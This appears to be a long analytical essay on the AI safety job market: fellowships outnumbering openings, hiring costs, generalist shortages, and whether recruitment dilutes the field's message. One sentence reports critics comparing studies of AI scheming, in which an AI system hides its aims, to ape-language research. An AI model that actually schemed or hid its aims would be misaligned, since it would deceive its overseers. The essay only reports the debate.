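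AI has made written applications less useful. People in the study described AI-written applications as a growing problem, and some CVs matched the job description too perfectly to be genuine. One recruiter called such applicants and found they couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. When anyone can produce a convincing application, employers depend more on people they know, who are mostly already in the field.

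Experience doesn't guarantee good work either. One organisation gave trials to people with impressive backgrounds in operations and found them "surprisingly underperformant". Someone with a less suitable CV did very well by being thorough, ordering tasks sensibly and using independent judgment. This supports using work tests, which also give unknown candidates a chance. But a test has to resemble the job, and one applicant in the study took a test that covered different skills from those in the job description.

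Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than fill it with the wrong person. A commenter who had worked in regulated finance replied that firms there accept an occasional bad hire and worry more about vacancies. The comparison is a little unfair to an organisation of eight people, where one bad hire is an eighth of the staff and may take up much of a founder's time. But leaving the post empty also reduces the organisation's capacity by an eighth, and many in the field believe they have only a few years. An eight-month search makes sense only if the extra stages make a bad hire much less likely, and the study found no evidence on whether they do.

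Employers also disagree about what they need. Some put mission alignment first, meaning commitment to reducing AI risk, because they think they can teach everything else. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone who applies for a modestly paid job in an obscure field has already shown some commitment. In the pair's earlier interviews, one organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved its efficiency. Others doubted that this would work for research managers, who have to follow the researchers' work.

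Much of this disagreement concerns generalists, people who do operations, management, programme or field-building work rather than research. A commenter on Marais's first post argued that if demand for them were so high, they wouldn't have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and suggested saying that the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, accepted the point but couldn't see how to put it in an advert. Adding "senior" to the title discourages talented young people, and asking for "highly skilled" applicants mostly tests their confidence. Referrals from people he trusted worked better, but he acknowledged that they kept him from hiring outside his own circle.

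Marais suggested that organisations hire freelancers for short projects. The employer gets a finished piece of work and can judge the person's ability, while the freelancer gets paid and gains a portfolio piece. This would suit a designer or communications specialist better than a prospective chief of staff, but it costs far less than an eight-stage hiring process and lets freelancers keep their other clients.

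### The Generator Residency

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, a programme to train generalists. They argued that employers won't trust an untested person with an important job, and that newcomers outside research have nothing like a research fellowship in which to prove themselves.

Their main evidence is their own experience and that of organisations they know. They say a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, of whom often no more than five meet the core requirements. These are strong mission alignment, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Requiring knowledge of AI safety rules out almost every outsider. A hospital administrator who has run large programmes for twenty years counts as unqualified until she has learned the field, so the low number partly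 reflects how the organisations define a qualified applicant.

Kairos and Constellation defend the requirement by distinguishing two kinds of operations work. For "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, they say an experienced professional usually needs no background in AI safety. For "soft ops", such as running programmes or finding talent, they think knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise, because someone without it will miss good opportunities. The dispute is therefore largely about how long that knowledge takes to learn. If a capable manager can learn it in weeks, as some employers in the interview study believed, teaching experienced managers about AI safety would be quicker than giving young enthusiasts years of management experience.

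The residency's founders designed it for ambitious junior people, who would spend three months in Berkeley on their own projects, with experienced generalists as mentors. Residents received $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. Marais hoped for opportunities that didn't require moving away for months, which is especially hard for people with children.

The first 27 residents arrived in June. According to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, some worked as chiefs of staff, helped publish an AI scenario or built research tools. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and started a workshop series for new managers, who usually get no training. Most projects, though, involved recruiting, training or placing other people. These projects give future field-builders useful practice, but they add newcomers looking for work before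 they add jobs.

Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have full-time work within 12 months of the programme's end, which means by August 2027. Kairos already calls the first cohort successful and is hiring someone to make the residency more ambitious. It also plans workshops for mid-career professionals.

Two of the residents' projects may do more for experienced outsiders than the residency itself. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September where professionals from fields such as government, law and finance could meet people working in AI safety and find out where they might fit. It is free and takes a long weekend, so people can attend without first giving up their jobs.

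The other project, Bryan Sukidi's Talent Commons, deals with what happens after a rejection. Singh (2026) reports in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* that when he wanted candidates from another organisation's applicant pool, he had to find the right contact, ask for the list and search it by hand. Talent Commons would let organisations share what they learn about applicants in a database, with the applicants' consent. An outsider who came second after eight months of tests could then show that result to the next employer instead of starting again. Later employers might also see a bad result, though candidates will be able to see and withdraw their entries.

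## Why there are too many applicants and still unfilled jobs

Talent Commons would help organisations share what they know about applicants, but it wouldn't change how many people apply or how many jobs exist. Applicants can also be badly matched to the jobs available, as happened at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One round of its three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications. IAPS was also hiring someone to help run the fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied, according to 80,000 Hours.

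Other organisations report much the same. One received 670 applications for a single post, while other posts stay empty for months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than Ivy League universities, and that many fellowships leave places unfilled.

The 3% figure makes entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one place if the decisions were independent. But programmes look for similar people, so a few applicants probably get several offers while most get none. Nobody has published how many different people apply.

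### How many fellows there are for each new post

Kairos and Constellation expect around 2,000 people to train as research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 as fellows in all other areas. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes that year.

The best available figures for jobs come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 1,100 people work in the field. Curves fitted to the staff totals show technical staff growing by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At 20 to 30% growth, the field would add 220 to 330 posts in a year. With 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, there would be about six to eleven fellows for each new post.

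That calculation needs several corrections, most of which improve the outlook for fellows. The growth rates are probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are therefore counted from 2010 onwards, which inflates the early totals. The author's separate estimates of 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025 give growth of about 40% a year, though part of that increase comes from finding organisations that the earlier list had missed.

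The total of 1,100 is probably too low as well. One reader noticed that each new version of the analysis raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true total might be 50% or even 100% higher than the current count. The author thought the changed method explained some of the revisions. A reader of the EA Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out that the count also leaves out people who do safety work under another name. No similar count exists for 2026, but a field of about 2,000 would fit both the inference from the revisions and BlueDot's estimate from late 2025.

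Some fellows also appear more than once. Chris Clay, who has studied how people enter the field, collected profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine well-known fellowships, of whom about 12% had already done another fellowship. Finally, people leave their jobs, which can create openings without any growth. The last row of the table assumes that 10% leave each year, which is a guess. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

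| Assumption | Openings in a year | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 people in the field, growth of 20–30%, 2,000–2,500 fellows | 220–330 | 6–11 |
| Leave out the 12% who have done a fellowship before | 220–330 | 5–10 |
| Start from a field of 2,000 | 400–600 | 3–5 |
| Add openings left by the 10% who leave | 600–800 | 2–4 |

Even in the last row, most fellows would be left without a new job in the field if they all wanted one at once. Some don't need one, because they go back to a doctorate or already have a job. But fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship, including the experienced professionals whom HIP and Successif advise. Many openings are for managers, operations staff or senior researchers, so they don't suit a new research fellow.

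The ratio could improve in 2027. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is using a grant to roughly triple its capacity. But the number of jobs won't triple everywhere, because some of the money pays for computing and higher salaries, and the largest grants cover several years.

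### Why 80% of past fellows could find work

A surplus of this size seems to contradict the claim that about 80% of fellows stay in AI safety. MATS reported that share for its early alumni, and Clay arrived at about the same figure for his nine fellowships. If 80% of 2,000 research fellows stayed in 2026, that would be 1,600 people, more than the 2025 analysis counted in the entire field.

Both can be true mainly because the 80% describes earlier years. Clay collected profiles from nine programmes over several years, and together they number about a third of the fellows expected in 2026. The field found room for a few hundred carefully chosen people, but that is weak evidence that it can do the same for 2,000 in one year.

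"Staying" also includes people without permanent jobs. About 11% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards, and MATS's 2024 survey counted independent researchers living on grants. Clay warned that his result was only a rough guide. He worked quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged by eye who worked in AI safety. The nine fellowships are also among the field's best known, so the figure may not apply to others.

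Other programmes report shares from 25% to 90%. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme in London, reports 90%, but only in recruitment posts. Talos, a European policy fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term.

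The 80% figure is believable for selective programmes up to about 2024, but it is a poor forecast for 2026 fellows. If training has grown faster than hiring, the share should fall when programmes report on those fellows, provided the programmes haven't changed what they count.

### The jobs that limit other jobs

The jobs that stay unfilled tend to be ones that other jobs depend on. A research fellow needs a supervisor, and when MATS interviewed employers, it found too few people who could supervise. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd wrote that he regards mentors, who volunteer their time, as MATS's main clients, and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Training more fellows makes this shortage worse at first, because fellowships rely on the same senior researchers who would supervise new employees.

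Funders have a similar problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but rely on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it achieves. Each unfilled post there may delay grants that would have paid for many other posts. Its technical team has tripled in a year, and at Longview Philanthropy, another funder, the number of grantmakers rose from four to ten. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that teams can't grow much faster without losing quality, though neither funder has said so.

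IAPS was looking for someone in the same position. A capable organiser could help dozens of fellows, so one missing organiser matters more than one missing fellow. A field can therefore be short of staff while hundreds of people who want to join it cannot find a place.

Clay argued in 2025 that the training programmes helped to create this problem. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and those accepted no more than 2% of applicants. He also cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism said they most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and dealing with the media.

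He thought the bias towards research did harm in three ways. It kept out people who would make excellent advocates or managers but only fairly good researchers. It also taught newcomers that research was the normal way into the field, so they kept applying for fellowships and seldom wrote to organisations that needed other kinds of help. And it gave researchers an advantage even in other jobs, because employers recognise a fellowship as a sign of commitment to the cause. He imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One had been a MATS fellow and then a research manager, while the other had a business degree and had managed people for years at a technology company. He expected employers to trust the first candidate's motives more.

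An experienced hiring manager replied that he would also choose the researcher, though for a different reason. He had taught technical people to manage, but he couldn't give a manager enough technical understanding to decide which research mattered. A former civil servant who teaches mathematics agreed, having once tried to teach technical skills to non-technical staff at an EA organisation and seen them all drop out.

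The reply is convincing when applied to people who lead research teams, but much less so for those who run fellowships, handle the press or manage offices, and those jobs are a large part of what Clay was writing about. The estimates for 2026 suggest that the imbalance he described has continued, with nearly seven research fellows for every fellow in other work. But some of the 2,000 may be doing policy research, so the figures don't measure a shortage of policy specialists.

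Employers have a reason to be more careful about taking on beginners for roles outside research. A commenter on Clay's argument pointed out that a poor research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, whereas poor operations work can do real damage to an organisation.

Employers may also be looking in too few places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. A reader called this astounding and listed the environmental, labour, religious and voter registration movements, among others, as counterexamples. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is more than 130 years old and has chapters in every state. Its organisers would have to learn about AI, but they already know how to find volunteers and keep local groups running, which the student clubs at several universities had trouble doing.

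Location and formal requirements make some vacancies hard to fill. Policy jobs are often in Washington or Brussels and may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Most fellowships are in the United States or Britain, so there can be many applicants worldwide but few who could legally take a given job.

How much each of these explanations contributes is uncertain. Thomas-Walters wrote that she had seen no public test of whether a shortage of talent or organisations' limited capacity to absorb people holds the field back more. She suggested collecting data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each hire, and asking managers why their searches failed. If research posts fill within weeks and operations posts take eight months, more research fellowships won't help much.

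### What it costs to choose from hundreds of people

Reading 670 applications for five minutes each takes 56 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's time. In the small organisations that make up much of the field, that person may be the founder. At 30 seconds each, it takes under six hours.

The applicants together spend far more time. If each application takes four hours, 670 people spend 2,680 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work, applying for one job. This estimate may be too high, because AI now writes many applications. But even if nine in ten took almost no effort, the other 67 people would still have spent 268 hours. Work tests and interviews add to the total. The employer doesn't pay applicants for the time they spend writing, so it has little reason to ask for less.

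People further on in their careers have the most to lose. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* uses a simple model of the cost of trying to switch, and concludes that the usual advice suits students better than professionals who would have to give up a good position. A student who applies for six months without success has still learned something about AI, but a professional with a family may have lost half a year's salary.

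All this effort is harder to justify because it may not reliably find the best people. Thomas-Walters cites ratings that LawrenceC, a writer on the subject, collected from one senior researcher, covering 60 junior AI safety researchers. Using a ten-point scale, the senior researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at first, from memory, and then rated them again on later evidence. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings rose or fell a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. Of the two who turned out best, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

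If two applicants start half a point apart and their ratings later change independently, following a bell curve, the lower-rated applicant will end up ahead about 40% of the time. If they start three points apart, this happens only about 6% of the time. First impressions can therefore separate strong applicants from weak ones, but they are little help in choosing between the last person admitted and the first person rejected. These figures rely on one researcher's recollections, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

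More tests may not solve the problem. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, from MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 round, examined whether extra information would have improved predictions of which applicants mentors ranked. A test of research taste helped most, but the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Mentors' rankings are also an uncertain guide to who will do good research.

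Programmes that leave places empty often admit only applicants who meet a fixed standard. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, described a typical case in which 15 of 100 applicants met the standard, so 10 of the course's 25 places went unfilled. In this person's experience, the best three participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and those three almost never include anyone from near the bottom of the accepted list.

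This applies the idea of heavy-tailed talent to admissions, and the same idea would also explain why employers would rather leave a post empty than hire an adequate candidate. 80,000 Hours says that the few people who meet an employer's requirements tend to receive several offers, and that there is often a significant gap between the best candidate and the next. An organisation that loses its first choice may therefore hire nobody.

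However, heavy tails and unreliable selection lead to different advice. If a few people matter enormously and employers can recognise them, it makes sense to wait for them, but if employers often can't, a higher bar rejects some of them too, and giving more people short, cheap trials would be better. The account from ML4Good suggests that selectors do recognise the top few, while the ratings LawrenceC collected suggest that they sometimes don't. Neither source includes follow-up data on the people who were turned away.

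Some of the waste is easy to reduce whichever view is right. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that programmes tell rejected applicants if they met the standard and missed out only for lack of places, and send them a list of similar programmes with open applications. Programmes could also let applicants whom another programme narrowly rejected go straight to the interview. Astra and MATS look alike from outside but use different criteria, so one may well accept someone the other has rejected.

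### Do rejected recruits go on to build more powerful AI?

AI safety programmes that attract talented engineers and turn most of them away could supply recruits to the companies whose work the programmes worry about, because capabilities work needs many of the same skills.

In 2023, readers of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan's comparison of student clubs, discussed how many capabilities researchers outreach produces for each safety researcher. He had written that there was already so much excitement about AGI that outreach might do more good than harm even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and that the real ratio was far better. When a reader asked for a number, the person who replied guessed one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, with one for every 20 as the middle estimate, but added that they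 didn't really trust the guess. They reasoned that clubs seldom interest students in AI who weren't interested already.

Another commenter said they would be surprised if the share going into capabilities work was that low. One commenter knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes, couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs, and now worked on capabilities. Another knew recent graduates who were applying for both kinds of job. A third had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't get a safety job.

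The best later figure comes from Clay, who estimated in 2025 that about 4.5% of the fellows in his data, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Roughly 80% had stayed in AI safety, so the ratio is about 1 to 18, close to the guess from 2023. The match is partly luck, because some of the 30 may work in policy or sales, and Clay's figure leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies. MATS's 2024 survey also found very few former fellows doing capabilities work.

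All these people had won a place on a fellowship, but the worry is mainly about those who didn't. None of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited has published what happened to the people it rejected. Many of those people would have worked in AI anyway. A machine learning engineer who joins an AI company after MATS rejects her may have gone back to her original plan, and she may be more careful there because of what she has read. But a mathematics student who learned to program language models in a safety club might otherwise have gone into finance.

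The relative size of the two fields affects how much this matters. One commenter in the 2023 discussion estimated that there were about 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If there were 20,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that produced 20 safety researchers and one capabilities researcher would enlarge the safety field by 2% and the capabilities field by 0.005%. The programme would do harm overall only if the capabilities researcher was exceptionally good or the 20 safety researchers achieved very little.

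That reassurance depends on most recruits finding safety work, which was easier when there were fewer of them. If half of the 2,000 research fellows of 2026 found no work in the field, a thousand people with recent experience with language models would be looking for jobs, and AI companies would be eager to hire them.

To find out, Thomas-Walters has proposed that programmes use the scores they already give applicants to compare those just above and just below the cutoff, much as MATS could do with its waiting list. A search of public profiles eighteen months after the decision would show who was working on AI safety, and could also record who was working on capabilities. Most cohorts are too small for this alone, so several programmes would have to combine their data, with the applicants' consent or another legal basis. Kidd objected to choosing some fellows at random, a different proposal,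 because a poor match would waste scarce mentors' time. Comparing past applicants would avoid that problem.

### The case for recruiting more people anyway

A surplus of applicants doesn't prove that the field has enough people. Olson (2026) suggested in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one airliner. That is below even the 2025 analysis's count, but the field is certainly tiny compared with the industry its members hope to influence. A reader of the growth analysis estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than the number of technical safety staff. If so, the safety field could grow quickly and still become a smaller share of the people working on AI.

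Recruiters also rely on the assumption that a few people are far better than the rest, so a larger pool should contain a better top candidate. The size of the gain depends on how unequally ability is distributed. If ability follows a bell curve, doubling a pool of 670 applicants raises the expected ability of the best one by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. If it follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, which is much more unequal, the increase is about 41%. Nobody has measured which distribution better fits AI safety research, and the employer benefits only if it picks the right person out of 1,340.

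The value of recruiting one more applicant depends mostly on who that person is. If 670 people of similar promise have applied for a job, one more has about a 1 in 671 chance of being the best of them. If four qualified people have applied to run a fellowship, a fifth has a 1 in 5 chance. There is therefore a strong case for recruiting more managers, founders and experienced organisers, but a weak one for recruiting another student who wants to do a research fellowship, unless she is exceptional or has a skill that few applicants have. General appeals mostly attract students who want research fellowships, because there are more of them.

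Money could create more posts. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations. Founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, or more in exceptional cases. According to *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving will also send out talent scouts, approach people directly and pay a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

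If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including computing, $20 million would pay for 25 people for two years. Ten such organisations would add 250 jobs, about as many as the whole field added in a year at the growth rates in the 2025 analysis. Coefficient Giving has already backed Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, with $160 million.

But founders are scarce for some of the same reasons as managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that researchers have more status in AI safety than people who run organisations, so a good researcher has little reason to risk starting one. But it found no solid data on whether there are too few founders, and incubators don't publish how many good candidates they see. *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", but that is the view of a funder with money to spend, and someone who has applied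 for many jobs may see it differently.

If Tailwind's founders come from existing safety organisations, each new organisation will take a senior member of staff from an old one, and the total number of supervisors won't rise. Coefficient Giving seems aware of this, since it particularly wants founders from the leading AI companies. Those founders would add to the supply of experienced people, and some would be leaving capabilities work. Even then, they would probably first hire people who need little supervision, so beginners might wait a year or more before they could get the new jobs.

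Smaller grants can create work sooner. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists several sources, including Manifund, which can make a grant within days, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. A grant lets a fellow keep working without waiting for an employer, but she then has to work without a supervisor, and employers say most beginners can't do that yet.

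## Does the message lose its content as it spreads?

The AI safety field lacks managers, founders and organisers, and to find them it has to recruit people who have never followed the arguments about AI. Some EA members worry that the message will become diluted as it spreads to these people. They use "diluted" to describe three separate problems.

The message can lose its content in three ways. First, recruits can learn a simplified argument. Several of the technology workers who called Jen had heard of AI safety but not the argument for it, and thought it meant keeping abusive content off websites. Second, recruits can understand the danger but join without the altruistic reasoning that led EA to it, perhaps because they fear for their own children. Third, the term "AI safety" can widen until it covers unrelated work. A better course would correct a simplified argument, but it wouldn't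 stop a company from calling ordinary product testing "safety research".

### Why the Centre for Effective Altruism chose slow growth

The usual argument for caution comes from *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), written at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Message fidelity is how much of an idea's content and reasoning survives as people pass it on. EA's audiences picked up the main claim but lost the reasoning and the exceptions.

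One example is earning to give, the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Whether this is true of someone depends on what else they are good at and who would otherwise take the job. MacAskill had worked through such questions in a 15-page philosophy paper. When he and others explained the idea to journalists, one resulting headline was "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

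Vaughan judged each way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it has room for, how much detail it allows, whether people might change their minds in that setting, and whether the speaker can learn from their reactions. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation or a multi-day conference does well.

The case for going slowly also relied on a model in Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?*, which tracks how much people know about a movement and how favourably they feel towards it. Someone who first hears a crude version of the movement's ideas may dislike it and be harder to persuade later. Publicity could therefore bring in members this year but reduce the number who might ever join. This assumes that many people would like EA if they understood it properly. Vaughan also described how a term can weaken, so that a "high-impact" cause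 might come to mean any cause with some evidence behind it, but wasn't sure this was a serious danger.

The centre moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, local groups and conferences. It also tried to establish some of its ideas in universities.

By these standards, BlueDot's 25-hour course is a good way to explain AI risk and a 34-minute video is a poor one. But a video can lead to something better, as it did for Marais, who saw the one about AI 2027 and then took an introductory EA course. The risk the model describes applies to the millions who watched and went no further, and the harm depends on what they now believe. Vaughan later supported less caution about publicising effective giving, because people who misunderstand it do little damage. Misunderstanding the argument about AI could do more, since someone who half understands it might conclude that the right people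 must build AI first.

Readers can follow a careful explanation of AI's dangers and still draw a conclusion that many people in AI safety regret. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the danger at book length, and it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

### Zabel's case for a shorter argument

The fidelity model doesn't cover which parts of the message a recruit needs. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on growing the longtermist part of EA, which gives great weight to future generations, thought recruiters were asking people to accept too much. In *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), which began as a memo for a retreat in July 2022, she argued that people don't need longtermism or EA to see why it matters to address existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

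Many of Zabel's colleagues had come to the subject through EA and then longtermism, but by 2022 most of them feared a much nearer danger. Like Jeyapragasan, she thought that fear for oneself and one's family was reason enough to act, and that the philosophy put some people off. She suggested imagining that everyone in the field woke up with no memory of how they got there, and doubted they would choose EA and longtermism as the best way to recruit help.

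About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, an enormous number even without counting people not yet born. If the chance is one in a million, the figure is 8,000, and the case for making AI the top priority has to rest mostly on future generations. Zabel's shorter argument therefore depends on the risk being fairly large and near-term. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends discussing features of the world rather than longtermism as an abstract theory.

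She wanted to shift a moderate amount of effort to courses, events and groups about existential risk for a few years, while keeping the EA route strong. She thought the best argument against her view was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the existential-risk argument alone. This seemed less true by 2023. She also accepted that recruits without EA's values could be less helpful if priorities changed. For example, if the welfare of digital minds came to seem more important than controlling AI, someone who joined to protect their family might have no reason to care about it.

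Her readers pressed this point. OllieBase noted that people have an incentive not to disagree with a funder, and suggested that EA might have taken much longer to notice AI if it had fixed on a simple message about effective charities in the early 2010s. Jelle Donders made the usual defence of general outreach, that people who compare problems can switch to other problems when priorities change, and added that a group recruited only to AI could become dogmatic. Nick Laing, who later questioned 80,000 Hours' change of direction, thought lasting movements needed a worked-out philosophy. He expected many people to agree with a warning about extinction but very few to devote their lives to acting on it.

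OllieBase and Donders's argument is strong for the people who decide which problems deserve money and people's time. It is weaker for a security engineer, who can protect a model from thieves without an opinion about which cause should come next. EA needs some people who keep comparing problems, but not every recruit has to.

### What organisers saw

Jeyapragasan's account of the student clubs offers some evidence for each side. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, he wrote that the clubs emphasised careful reasoning less than EA groups did, and that stressing it there felt slightly unnatural, even though alignment is confusing and researchers get little feedback when they are wrong. But he had the impression, with low confidence, that the most involved students asked how they could reduce the risk most, rather than which part of the problem was most interesting. The organisers had also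 come from EA, so a club whose founders had no contact with the movement might turn out differently.

Jeyapragasan thought many people in the field didn't share EA's moral motives, while Zabel knew few who had joined because of the existential-risk argument alone. Both could be right, since someone may enter through an EA group and stay out of fear for their family. But both were giving impressions, not counts. The influences people listed in the funder's 2023 survey don't settle the question, because they show how people entered the field and not why they stay.

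The evidence on who stays in the field is no better. The claim that altruists stay longer is plausible but unproven. A reader of Jeyapragasan's comparison believed that EA members tended to stay long term, assumed that someone had measured this, and said it remained to be seen whether AI safety recruits would too. MATS reports that 75% of its earlier alumni work in the field, but that figure isn't broken down by what first interested them. A programme could test Laing's prediction by recording each applicant's reasons for wanting to work on AI and checking five years later who was still doing it.

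### The distance from universities

Long conversations and referrals preserve an argument partly because they take place among people who already know one another, which is also a drawback of slow, personal recruitment. Passing an idea on accurately also doesn't make it right, and a small group can preserve a mistake perfectly.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how this happened in research. Until recently, most academics considered alignment a fringe interest. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Companies had the best models and far more computing power. Publishing was also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI.

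Researchers therefore built their own institutions. They share work on preprint servers and on LessWrong, an online forum, where others in the field respond within days. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy.

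Some of the drawbacks are visible. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group has compared studies of scheming, where an AI system hides its aims, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. Many of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous AI, so these authors may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics take the risk seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

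Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field Transformer criticises. That makes the criticism harder to dismiss as an attack from outside. Universities don't offer an easy remedy, because peer review in computer science has its own problems, including reviewers who hand papers to ChatGPT. The most practical answer may be to bring in more critics without waiting for journals, for example through FAR.AI's workshops. This would help with a problem that student recruitment can make worse, because fellows who learn research from a mentor also learn which questions the mentor thinks are worth asking.

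### The distance from the public

The public is even further removed from the field. Transformer's spring 2026 article cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts from about two years earlier. Their most common complaints about their own community were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One of them, Richard Ngo, said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives when its actions so often look like seeking power. Daniel Filan of METR asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change.

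In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested in San Francisco against the AI race. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far larger crowds. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy thinks campaigners should start with what people already fear and then show them that the same unaccountable companies cause the larger danger.

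Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" that takes up every complaint and drops its concern with extinction. He also thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

Their disagreement partly depends on what the recruits are needed for. A voter can help pass a good law without understanding alignment, but a researcher who doesn't understand it can't do much. The person drafting the law also needs to know why alignment matters. Otherwise, the bill may satisfy everyone who is angry about data centres without regulating the most dangerous systems. McCoy replies that Congress will act anyway, and that groups who stay out of the process will have no say in the result.

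Public campaigning also makes mistakes more damaging. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. The case clearly illustrates Vaughan's worry, though the distortion came from the organisation's own spokesman rather than from someone who misheard him.

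### Horizon and the EA name in Washington

The collapse of FTX may have hurt EA's name among the general public less than its members feared. Jeyapragasan cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX. Inside the field, the name still helps people find grants, jobs and colleagues who trust them. In politics, it has become a liability. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

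The Horizon Institute for Public Service shows how much of that liability a new name can remove. It trains people with technical knowledge and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The program began inside Open Philanthropy, which advertised for applicants interested in AI and biotechnology and expected the first placements in 2022. It later became a separate nonprofit whose name doesn't mention EA.

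In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject, and that a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Lazzaro called the influence covert. That is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised both the fellowship and the kinds of office it would fund, although a voter reading about a new bill would probably not have known to look there.

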